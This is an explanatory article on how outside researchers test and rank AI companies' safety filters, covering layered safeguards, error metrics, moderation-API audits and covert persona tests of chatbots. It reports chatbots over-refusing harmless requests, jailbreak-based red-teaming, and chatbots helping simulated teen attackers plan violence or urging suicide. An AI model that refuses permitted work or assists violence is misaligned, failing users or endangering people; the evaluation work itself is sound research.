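# How outside researchers compare the safety filters of competing AI companies

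## What is being compared, and what an outside tester can see

A safety filter is any part of an AI product that stops it from producing or passing on harmful content. Companies that sell chatbots, language models and content-screening services all run such filters, but they keep most of the details private, including the code, the exact thresholds and the logs of what got through. Academics, non-profits, security firms, journalists and government institutes therefore test the filters from outside. They send in requests, record the responses, and publish tables that rank the vendors (the companies that make or run the filters).

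A vendor's filter is usually a series of steps, and the tester sees only the final output. A ranking of this kind treats the whole series as a single filter.

### One request, several filters

A purchasing system asked a language model about a detection tube, an instrument that measures low concentrations of gas in workplaces. The request was harmless, but the service blocked it. A customer described the case in *Azure OpenAI API HTTP 400 content filter error*, a post on the support pages of Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. The sequence below shows the layers that such a request can meet. It combines several companies' documents, and no single vendor describes exactly this sequence.

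The first layer of checks applies to the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if it carries on, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user, or delay the start of an answer while it runs further checks. A tester who sends two thousand questions about nerve agents would probably notice this layer, though someone buying gas tubes never would.

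The input classifier, a separate program, then reads the prompt and sorts it as acceptable or not. The gas-tube request seems to have stopped here, since it returned an "HTTP 400" error, which Microsoft documents as the response to a prompt its filter rejects. The accompanying record marked every category of harm as safe or undetected except one, which it flagged at medium severity.

A prompt that passes the filter reaches the model, which may still refuse it. Developers train models to refuse, for instance by showing them examples of refusals or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists these methods in its survey of safeguards and leaves open whether they can be made robust. It groups classifiers separately, along with "probes", small classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its text. Some vendors also run monitors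 that read the model's written reasoning before it answers, as the non-profit FAR.AI notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Last, an output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still producing it. The vendor may also keep checking after the answer is sent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists offline monitoring and access controls alongside its classifiers and safety training.

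The layers also overlap. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when a classifier suspects a user of trying to generate spam or malware, it can add instructions to the system prompt, the hidden text that tells the model how to behave. The model's cautious reply then looks like its own decision, though a classifier prompted it. Anthropic has since merged two layers. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads each output together with its input. Attackers had been hiding the harm in the link between question and answer, which neither of the separate classifiers could detect.

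### What comes back

The tester ultimately gets an answer, a refusal in ordinary prose, an error, a label, or occasionally a score. How much this reveals about which layer was responsible depends on the vendor and on whether the tester uses the programming interface (the API) or the chatbot's website, which shows only what the vendor chooses to display.

Anthropic's API gives testers a fair amount of information about refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three signals: a stop signal from a classifier, which can include a category such as "cyber"; an error for input that fails validation; and plain text when the model itself refuses. But customers can have a second Claude model retry a refused request, and a tester who has turned this on may attribute the second model's answer to the first.

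Google's configurable filter scores content for both the probability and the severity of harm. Google's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample response in which a blocked answer has a probability score of about 0.95 for dangerous content. But the list of reasons for a block also includes "unspecified" and "other". From Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, the configurable filter is off by default, and it returns no scores when off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes a second set of protections, which covers severe harms such as child exploitation and which customers cannot turn off. A tester who accepts the default settings is therefore measuring the built-in protections and the model's training, without the filter that a cautious customer might have added.

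Paying customers can also struggle to tell whether the filter or the model refused a request. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported setting Azure's violence and self-harm filters to their weakest level and still getting refusals on routine requests such as booking a medical appointment. The wording of the refusals suggests that they came from the model, but it isn't conclusive, and Mujtaba asked Microsoft to investigate the filter.

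In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts. Of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 carried the same reason code, a general appeal to safety policy. This uniformity looks more like a few stock templates than case-by-case judgement. Still, the researchers could not separate the model from the filters around it, and they attribute their results to the "access path", the whole route by which a customer reaches the model.

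A tester in this position has black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and observe outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) contrast this with white-box access to a model's inner workings, which permits stronger attacks, and with "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, training data and the company's internal test results. They argue that black-box testing allows far less scrutiny and that auditors should at least disclose what access they had. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, and its results match how that system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, since outside testing can show a buyer whether a product will refuse a given request but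 generally can't show an engineer which part to repair.

### Filters on their own and filters built in

The filters discussed so far are ones that vendors wrap around their own models, but vendors also supply filters separately. A moderation API is a paid or free service that labels text or images as harmful or not. A guardrail is a filter that a developer adds to an AI application to screen its inputs, outputs, or both. Guardrails are often language models themselves. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* presents one that anyone can download and use to classify content against a policy they supply.

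Stand-alone filters are much easier to compare. The tester submits a text and gets a verdict on that text, with no chatbot in between to affect the result. For *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI products, sent the same 7,232 prompts to a range of guardrails and to OpenAI's moderation service. It ran most of the guardrails on its own machines but could reach OpenAI's service only over the internet.

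Mixing the two kinds of product in one ranking complicates comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that, for the Safety Index it launched in December 2026, the company tested closed models through their makers' own services, with filters included, and ran downloadable models locally without safety classifiers. The choice is defensible, because a malicious user of a downloadable model would leave the classifiers off, but it means that only some rows of the ranking describe a model with its filters.

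### Counting errors

A filter can fail by letting harmful content through (a false negative) or by blocking harmless content (a false positive). The invented figures below show how four filters might handle 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Filter | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through (false negatives) | Harmless, blocked (false positives) | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
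| Filter X, lenient setting | 80 | 20 | 5 | 95 |
| Filter X, strict setting | 95 | 5 | 30 | 70 |
| Blocks everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Blocks nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The top two rows show the same filter at different operating points. The operating point is the strictness setting, which determines how many errors of one kind the filter accepts to avoid errors of the other. Google lets customers change this setting themselves, while Anthropic changes it for them. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic widened what it calls a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. If a tester finds one vendor stricter than another, the reason may be a better classifier or just a different setting.

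A filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score if testers send only harmful requests. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 biology requests with an openly harmful aim and sent each one five times to 19 models. Seven models refused all 75 times, so they would tie for first in a ranking based on these requests alone. But on harmless questions about human proteins, the same seven models' refusal rates ranged from 3.0% (xAI's Grok 4.20) to 91.5% (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6).

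Testers therefore tend to combine the two rates, for example by subtracting the share of harmless requests blocked from the share of harmful requests blocked. Statisticians call the result Youden's *J*. It is 0.75 for the lenient setting in the table, 0.65 for the strict setting, and zero for both the filter that blocks everything and the one that blocks nothing. On the tests just described, Grok scores 0.97 and Kimi 0.085.

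Artificial Analysis used a different formula for its guardrail comparison, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of harmful content that the filter catches) and precision (the share of blocked content that is harmful). F1 penalizes indiscriminate blocking less, but the score depends on how much of the sample is harmful. The filter that blocks everything scores 0.67 on the table's even mix. It would score roughly 0.13 on ToxicChat, one of the three prompt collections in the comparison, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic.

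Testers still have to decide what counts as harmful, whatever formula they use. Weidener and colleagues also calculated *J* with a less clear-cut set of requests treated as harmful. These were ordinary-sounding research questions about toxins or about proteins from dangerous organisms. The score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Whether its filter is poor or sensible depends on whether a researcher with a legitimate project should get an answer to such questions.

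All these figures apply only to plainly worded requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a safety filter, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attack worked. If an attacker reworded the 100 harmful requests in the table and got harmful answers to 40 of them, the rate would be 40%, however well the filter had handled the plain versions.

A safeguard's measured failure rate depends heavily on whether the tester counts attempts or people. The security firm Gray Swan counts attempts. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that about 2.8% of the 5.7 million messages sent in the firm's public contest in November 2026 broke through a model's safeguards. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (about 26%) broke through at least once.

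A judge also has to decide whether an answer was harmful, or whether a reply was a refusal. The judge is a person or, increasingly, another language model. In the main run of RefusalBench, three models voted on each response, all from companies with no model being tested in that run. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for national-security risks that also measures excessive refusal, gives its model judges a separate marking scheme for every request. Judges make mistakes, which affect every score.

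### Who tests, and who wants the result

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University (2024) ran 24 models through five existing benchmarks for *HELM Safety* because each developer was reporting results on its own narrow selection of tests. FAR.AI, a non-profit, runs a leaderboard. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chat models against a reference set of other available models, and warns in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that a good grade therefore means relatively low risk, not none.

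Commercial testers can have a business interest in the companies whose products they compare, though this does not in itself discredit their results. Gray Swan publishes results for 78 models and, in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers evaluations to the laboratories that build such models. Artificial Analysis made its guardrail comparison in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA and included several NVIDIA guardrails, though it describes the analysis as independent.

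Government testers can often see more than other outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model before release. Such access has not always helped the public compare vendors. Kaiyom and colleagues complained that the UK institute had published results for five models without naming them.

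Buyers want a ranking to help them choose a model. A company that runs a children's service can tolerate many false positives but hardly any false negatives, while a laboratory that chains several automated steps together worries more about false positives, because one refusal can halt the whole chain. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make a common measure a condition of public purchasing, or use it to decide where to spend a limited testing budget. It also argues that comparing vendors serves the public interest because a person refused by one model will probably try another, so the weakest filter within reach matters more than the average one. A vendor that compares its new model only with its own previous one doesn't show which available filter is weakest.

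Outside comparisons follow three main designs. In the first, the tester runs content that people have already labelled harmful or harmless through each filter. This suits moderation APIs and guardrails because the tester can check every verdict against a known label. In the second, the tester poses as an ordinary user, perhaps a teenager or someone in distress, and records how each chatbot responds, often over a long conversation. MLCommons' benchmark uses single artificial prompts instead. In the third, the tester deliberately attacks the models. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into parts, automatically recombined them into several hundred thousand prompts, and reported each model's resistance as the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably.

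## Running the same labelled content through rival moderation services

In the simplest outside comparison, researchers give every service the same labelled texts and score its decisions against the labels. Because the texts are the same, differences in the scores come from the services.

Researchers can count each service's errors fairly easily, but ranking the services is harder because each has its own strictness setting and test collections contain a much higher proportion of harmful text than ordinary traffic does.

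### From labelled text to error rates

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested how well five commercial moderation APIs detect hate speech by sending them about five million queries. The services were Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation API, and Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

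The researchers started from four public collections of labelled text. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. The hate in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, contains hate that avoids slurs and obvious keywords. To make the labels more dependable, the researchers used only texts on which at least three annotators agreed. This probably also made the test easier, since it removed texts that people find hard to classify.

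Sending the texts is slow but cheap. Perspective accepted one query per second, so one pass through the roughly 105,000 texts would take about 29 hours. OpenAI's service accepted 25 per second. At Microsoft's price of $0.40 per thousand calls, a pass would cost about $42.

The tester then has to turn each answer into "block" or "allow". Each service scores several categories of harm, and the categories differ between vendors. Hartmann and colleagues picked the categories that best matched each collection's labels and took the highest score among them. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) used only the "identity attack" score from Perspective, one of the same services, because it comes closest to their definition of hate speech.

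With a verdict for every text, the tester can count both kinds of error. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the percentage of harmless texts that the service blocked, and the second is the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
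| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

No service performed best on every dataset. On Civil Comments, Amazon blocked fewer harmless texts and missed fewer harmful ones than OpenAI, but the reverse was true on HateXplain. Google blocked a lot of harmless text on every dataset. Perspective almost never blocked a harmless ToxiGen text, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful ones.

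The researchers give OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%, the same as Amazon's, but the error rates in the table imply about 81%. They also describe all four collections as evenly split between hateful and harmless texts, but their HateXplain figures are consistent only if about 59% of the texts were hateful. A filter that blocked everything would then be right about 59% of the time, so Google's 66% accuracy on HateXplain looks rather poor.

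The differences between vendors widen for texts about particular groups. Hartmann and colleagues measured them with a version of the AUC, which is the probability that a service scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect service gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%. For HateXplain texts about Jews, OpenAI's service reached 93% and Google's 31%. For ToxiGen texts about disabled people, OpenAI's reached 93% and Google's 41%. Google's service also labelled as toxic 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jews, half of which were harmless.

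### Changing only the name of the group

Texts about one group may be harder to classify than texts about another, so a high error rate for that group doesn't prove bias. Testers therefore take a sentence and change only the name of the group, so that any change in the score is caused by the name. For example, they might compare "my neighbour is gay" with "my neighbour is straight".

Hartmann and colleagues built about 35,000 such pairs, most from templates and the rest from real HateXplain posts. In each pair they compared a term for a minority with a term for the corresponding majority. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score on every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, while the broader "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Terms for Latin Americans mostly scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall and Amazon's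 the most, chiefly against Muslims and Jews, although that bias disappeared in sentences that were hateful anyway.

The swap results didn't always match the error rates. Google's service had blocked many harmless texts about Muslims, yet swapping in Muslim terms barely changed its scores. The researchers suspect that related words such as "Islam" triggered the blocks, and a swap test can detect bias only in the words it swaps.

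Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built their dataset by swapping parts of sentences. Each hostile sentence combines "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase, and in most cases a call to act against the group. Every group appears in the same 7,668 sentences, for a total of 958,500. The researchers added 318,750 positive and 60,000 neutral sentences to check for false positives.

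They sent these to seven systems. Three were moderation services, from OpenAI, the French company Mistral, and Jigsaw (Perspective). The other four were general chat models that the researchers asked to rate each sentence for hate speech: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The companies have since replaced these models, so the results are more useful as evidence of how far systems can diverge than as a buying guide.

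Mistral's moderation service gave the hostile sentences the highest average score, 0.943, and Perspective gave the lowest, 0.514. Mistral Large averaged 0.797, GPT-4o averaged 0.569, and the remaining three systems fell between 0.583 and 0.714. Scores were most similar for slurs and differed most for groups defined by education or by a shared interest, such as animal rights activists. The table shows some of the gaps for individual groups.

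| Sentences about | Tone | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | Hostile | Mistral moderation, 0.943 | OpenAI moderation, 0.417 |
| Christians | Hostile | Mistral moderation, 0.970 | GPT-4o and Perspective, 0.588 |
| Asians | Hostile | Mistral moderation, 0.999 | Perspective, 0.627 |
| Black people, using the most severe slur | Hostile | Mistral moderation and Claude, 1.0 | Perspective, 0.810 |
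| "Alt-right members" | Positive | Mistral moderation, 0.957 | GPT-4o, 0.000 |

Positive sentences helped distinguish two ways of detecting hate. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.03. Mistral's service seems to react to the group's name and OpenAI's to the tone of the sentence. The systems also disagreed on sentences that praised Black people but referred to them with a slur. Claude scored these between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. A platform that wants to keep slurs off its pages would prefer Claude's behaviour.

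Some of these gaps are smaller than they look, because the systems don't share a scale. Fasching and Lelkes compared scores with verdicts and worked out that Mistral's service flags a sentence above 0.629 and OpenAI's above about 0.40. A sentence scored 0.5 would therefore be flagged by OpenAI's service but not by Mistral's. The gap for "alt-right members" still matters, since 0.957 and zero fall on opposite sides of any plausible cut-off. The gaps for Christians and Asians may not make much practical difference.

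Some of the labels are also questionable. The list of groups includes Nazis and racists, and the hostile phrases include "are evil", so the dataset labels "All Nazis are evil" as hate speech, though a low score for that sentence may be correct.

### Three unnamed platforms at their strictest setting

Security companies run similar tests on the guardrails that cloud providers supply with language models. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three major cloud platforms as they stood before 10 March 2025. It was published by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. Unit 42 called the platforms 1, 2 and 3 to be impartial, so customers can't use the results to choose between them and nobody outside the company can check them.

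Unit 42 put the same language model behind all three sets of filters, switched on every filter and chose the strictest setting each platform offered. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts, including factual questions, maths problems and requests to review code. It also sent 123 malicious prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks, all of which had worked on some model before. The table shows the input filters' results. The last column combines the two rates as Youden's *J*.

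| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Malicious prompts blocked (of 123) | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) | 0.53 |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) | 0.90 |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (93%) | 0.80 |

Platform 3 blocked two more malicious prompts than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless ones. Maths questions made up 95 of Platform 3's 131 false positives. Platform 1's count of 65 blocked malicious prompts is slightly unreliable, because Unit 42 elsewhere reports that the platform missed 51, and the two figures don't add up to the 123 tested.

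The large gap between Platform 1 and the others nearly disappears when the model's own refusals and the output filters are included. In a separate run with the input filters off, the language model refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts. The output filters on Platforms 1, 2 and 3 caught 9, 13 and 8 more, leaving 5, 1 and 6 harmful answers respectively. A customer using the whole system would see little difference in safety, but a large difference in how often it blocks harmless requests such as maths homework.

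### Strictness mistaken for quality

Testing every platform at its strictest setting may not be a fair comparison, because each vendor decides how strict that setting is. Platform 1 may have a worse classifier than Platform 2, or a similar classifier with a more lenient top setting. One pair of error rates per platform isn't enough to tell which.

The invented example below shows how misleading this can be. Two filters score the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts from 0 to 1, and the tester blocks every text that scores at or above a cut-off.

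| Cut-off | Filter A: harmful missed | Filter A: harmless blocked | Filter A: total errors | Filter B: harmful missed | Filter B: harmless blocked | Filter B: total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 2 | 42 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 6 | 36 |

At the obvious cut-off of 0.5, Filter A makes 42 errors and Filter B makes 30. At 0.3, Filter A makes 20 and Filter B makes 40. Filter A is the better classifier. It gives harmful texts rather low scores, but it separates them well from harmless ones, and at 0.3 it makes fewer errors of both kinds than Filter B makes at 0.5. A tester who used 0.5 for both filters would have wrongly recommended Filter B.

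Something close to this happened in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues. On ToxiGen, Amazon's service was right about 70.4% of the texts and Perspective about only 61.6%. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, favoured Perspective by 82.9% to 79.2%. On Civil Comments, Amazon led on accuracy by 92.2% to 87.8%, and the AUCs were practically equal at 97.4% and 97.2%. The two services were about equally good at telling hateful comments from harmless ones, and Perspective was just operating more leniently. (Jigsaw also published Civil Comments, and Perspective did far worse on the other three collections.)

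AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones no customer would use, so it isn't a complete answer. A buyer who can tolerate blocking 1% of harmless messages would do better to set each vendor's filter to that limit and compare how much harmful content each one misses. Both methods require scores, and some services provide only a verdict.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples based on safety policies from fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity. They compared only final verdicts, partly because, they write, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails expose no scores. On the finance examples, Azure's filter caught none of the harmful content, OpenAI's newer moderation service caught 9.1% and Bedrock caught 53.0%. The figures for cybersecurity were 1.8%, 46.9% and 79.7%. A result near zero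 could come from a very lenient cut-off or from a filter with no category for insider trading. Adjusting the cut-off would help only in the first case, and verdicts alone don't show which case applies.

Other testers did get graded answers from Azure. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes severity levels from 0 to 7, and *Aetheria* (2025) describes levels of 0, 2, 4 and 6. In the *Aetheria* tests, the researchers counted level 2 and above as harmful because that cut-off worked best in their own trials. For OpenAI's service they used the ready-made verdict, so the comparison depends partly on the researchers having chosen Azure's cut-off while OpenAI chose its own.

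Graded answers allow a rough comparison across cut-offs. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) converted each service's levels into numbers and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all cut-offs and has a perfect score of 100. On general safety prompts in English, OpenAI's moderation service scored 88.0, Lakera Guard 82.4, Azure 80.0 and Google's Model Armor 79.1. A service with only a few levels has only a few possible cut-offs, so its curve is a cruder estimate than one from continuous scores.

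Tasawong and colleagues also tested different cut-offs for two downloadable guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, and found that both had their best F1 scores at around 0.1. A ranking that applied the customary cut-off of 0.5 to every system would have understated the performance of both.

A more open approach is to publish results at several cut-offs. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective at cut-offs of 0.38, 0.5 and 0.8 on 1,592 comments from German newspaper sites. A higher cut-off usually makes a larger share of the flags correct, but it also lets more hate speech through. The newspapers' moderators reviewed every comment anyway, so they cared more about missed hate speech than about false alarms, which is a reason to use a low cut-off.

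This openness is unusual. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that researchers tended to choose cut-offs study by study, often without reporting them. Jigsaw will shut Perspective down at the end of 2026, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, so researchers will still be able to redo some of the old comparisons at other cut-offs.

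### When one message in a hundred is harmful

About half the texts in a typical test collection are harmful, but the share on a real platform is much smaller. Tonneau and colleagues had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022, and on average 0.7% were hate speech. The share of harmful texts, called the prevalence, doesn't affect recall or the false-positive rate as long as the texts are of the same kind, but it strongly affects precision, the share of flags that are correct.

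An October 2026 audit in *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) provides real error rates for working through the effect. It tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial API that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, mainly for platforms with young users. The audit used 2,332 machine-written messages in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages. Many of the harmless messages, such as a genuine warning from a bank, closely resembled harmful ones.

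In the category of social engineering, where someone manipulates a person into handing over money or access, the API flagged 92.5% of the harmful English messages and 4.3% of the harmless ones. That is a good result by the standards of this section. If *r* is the share of harmful messages flagged, *f* the share of harmless messages flagged and *p* the prevalence, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

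The table applies this to 10,000 messages.

| Prevalence | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,625 | 215 | 96% |
| 10% | 925 | 387 | 71% |
| 5% | 463 | 409 | 53% |
| 1% | 93 | 426 | 18% |

The filter is equally good in every row. At 1% prevalence, there are so many harmless messages that the 4.3% wrongly flagged far outnumber the harmful ones. A moderator would open more than five flagged messages for every one that was harmful.

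Bullying and the recruitment of money mules (people who move stolen money through their own accounts) had lower false-positive rates of 1.7% each, but only about 35% of their flags would be correct at 1% prevalence. In the remaining three categories, the API flagged no harmless English messages. However, each category had fewer than 120 such messages, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%, in which case about one flag in five would be correct.

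These estimates are probably pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because Tuzhykov deliberately made the harmless messages difficult. The detection rates may be optimistic, because two families of language model wrote nearly all the test messages, and the API's recall was only 67.9% on 54 more that a third family wrote as a check. ImproveIT Solutions paid for the study after the vendor, Tuteliq, engaged it to do so. Tuteliq also supplied free access and could correct factual errors in the manuscript, but Tuzhykov reports that it had no editorial control.

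In the same audit, the API's risk score for gambling harm separated harmful English messages from harmless ones perfectly (an AUC of 100%), yet the API recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages. These misses came from a badly placed cut-off, but a tester who saw only the recommendations would have blamed the classifier. The vendor could have eliminated all errors on this test by moving the cut-off, without improving the classifier.

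The prevalence of malicious prompts can also change which product looks best. If 100 out of 10,000 prompts were malicious, Unit 42's rates imply that Platform 1 would block 53 malicious prompts and about 10 harmless ones, giving it a precision (the share of blocks that are correct) of 84%. Platform 2 would block 91 malicious prompts and about 59 harmless ones, for a precision of 61%. Platform 3 would block 93 malicious prompts and about 1,300 harmless ones, for a precision of 7%. Platform 3's figure depends a lot on how many users ask about maths, but almost any customer would think that blocking two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 didn't justify blocking so many more harmless ones.

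Real traffic differs from test collections in content as well as prevalence. Tonneau and colleagues measured Perspective's average precision, another summary over all cut-offs, on three kinds of English text. It was 95.1% on short sentences written to test specific skills, 58.9% on existing research datasets, and 10.1% on the random tweets. Part of this fall is due to the low prevalence of hateful tweets. A filter that scored tweets at random would get an average precision equal to the prevalence, here under 2%, so Perspective's result was more than five times better than chance. But the tweets were also harder to classify. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language, and the models the researchers tested often gave them the highest scores.

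## Comparing chatbots by posing as ordinary users

A labelled collection tests one text at a time, but people use chatbots in conversations. Asking for the address of a politician's office is harmless in itself, but more alarming from someone who has just described a grudge against that politician. A chatbot can detect the difference only if it takes the earlier messages into account. Testers who pose as ordinary users can supply that context.

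Posing as ordinary users shows researchers what responses a member of the public would get. The method is slow, and the results depend a good deal on how the tester portrays the user.

### Building the persona and the script

The tester invents a user with an age, a motive and a state of mind, and registers a matching account. They then write a script in which the user first reveals something worrying and later asks for something a dangerous person could use. They send the messages to each chatbot through its app or website and save the replies. People then "code" the replies, sorting each one into a category fixed in advance, such as "helped" or "refused".

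The simplest version of this method needs only one tester. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a psychiatrist who posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy with ten popular chatbots, several of which urged the boy to kill himself. One such reply shows that a product can endanger a child, but one person's handful of conversations can't establish how often this happens or which product is worst.

Testers often pose as teenagers because so many teenagers use chatbots. The advocacy group Common Sense Media found that more than 70% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for companionship, according to a PBS report on an earlier study of ChatGPT's advice to teenagers about drugs, alcohol and suicide.

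The tester also has to decide whether to follow a script. Sending every chatbot the same messages keeps the comparison fair. But after a refusal, the next scripted message may make little sense, whereas a real person would probably rephrase the question or argue. A tester who improvises behaves more like a determined user, but may push one chatbot harder than another.

### What only the app shows

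Consumer accounts often include a date of birth, which API requests usually don't, and a vendor may apply stricter rules to users who say they are children. A tester has to register as a child and use the app to find out whether those rules work.

The app can also have filters that the underlying model lacks. In its coverage of the study described below, Gizmodo mentions a filter notice that appeared after the chatbot had answered. A tester using the API might have received only the answer, while one using the app sees both and has to decide whether the filter worked if the user could read the answer first.

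Some chatbots, such as Snapchat's My AI, are features of a larger consumer product, so it makes sense to test them in the app. Covert testing also makes it harder for a vendor to treat the tester differently from other customers, because a tester posing as a teenager with a free account is harder to notice than an organisation sending thousands of benchmark prompts.

The main drawback of this method is its small scale. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation APIs, while the largest covert study in this section collected 720 responses. The vendor also controls which model answers and what hidden instructions it receives, and can change either during a study. If the app remembers earlier conversations, one scenario can affect the next unless the tester uses a new account each time. These problems make it hard to repeat a conversation often enough to learn how much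 the replies vary by chance.

### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, published *Killer Apps*, a study conducted with CNN. The researchers tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios and gathered 720 responses in November and December 2025. The scenarios included school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and assassinations.

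Researchers tested the chatbots using accounts for fictional 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The last two are companion apps, in which people talk to an artificial character or friend.

In each conversation, the invented user first gave signs of planning violence and then asked about places to target and about weapons. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that the researchers wrote clues into the prompts, including racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of "incels", an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. Hart, who covered the study for The Verge, describes the chatbots' failures as missed warning signs and, in some cases, outright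 encouragement.

The researchers coded whether each response assisted the user and whether it discouraged violence. A response could do both, for instance by giving an address and urging the user not to hurt anyone. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged violence.

If the 720 responses were spread evenly, each chatbot gave 72, or four for each scenario. The table uses the figure of 72 to convert some of the percentages that ASIS and Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* reported into approximate counts. The figure for Character.AI comes from the report's summary, which Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes* reproduces.

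| Chatbot | Reported result | Approximate number of responses, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% | 72 |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% | 70 |
| ChatGPT | Assisted in 61% | 44 |
| Claude | Discouraged violence in 76% | 55 |
| Character.AI | Encouraged violence in 7 cases | 7 |

Perplexity ranks below Meta AI by two responses, which is too small a difference to support a ranking. Both differ from ChatGPT by at least 26 responses. Yet all three count equally towards the headline that eight in ten chatbots were willing to help, because it uses a 50% cut-off.

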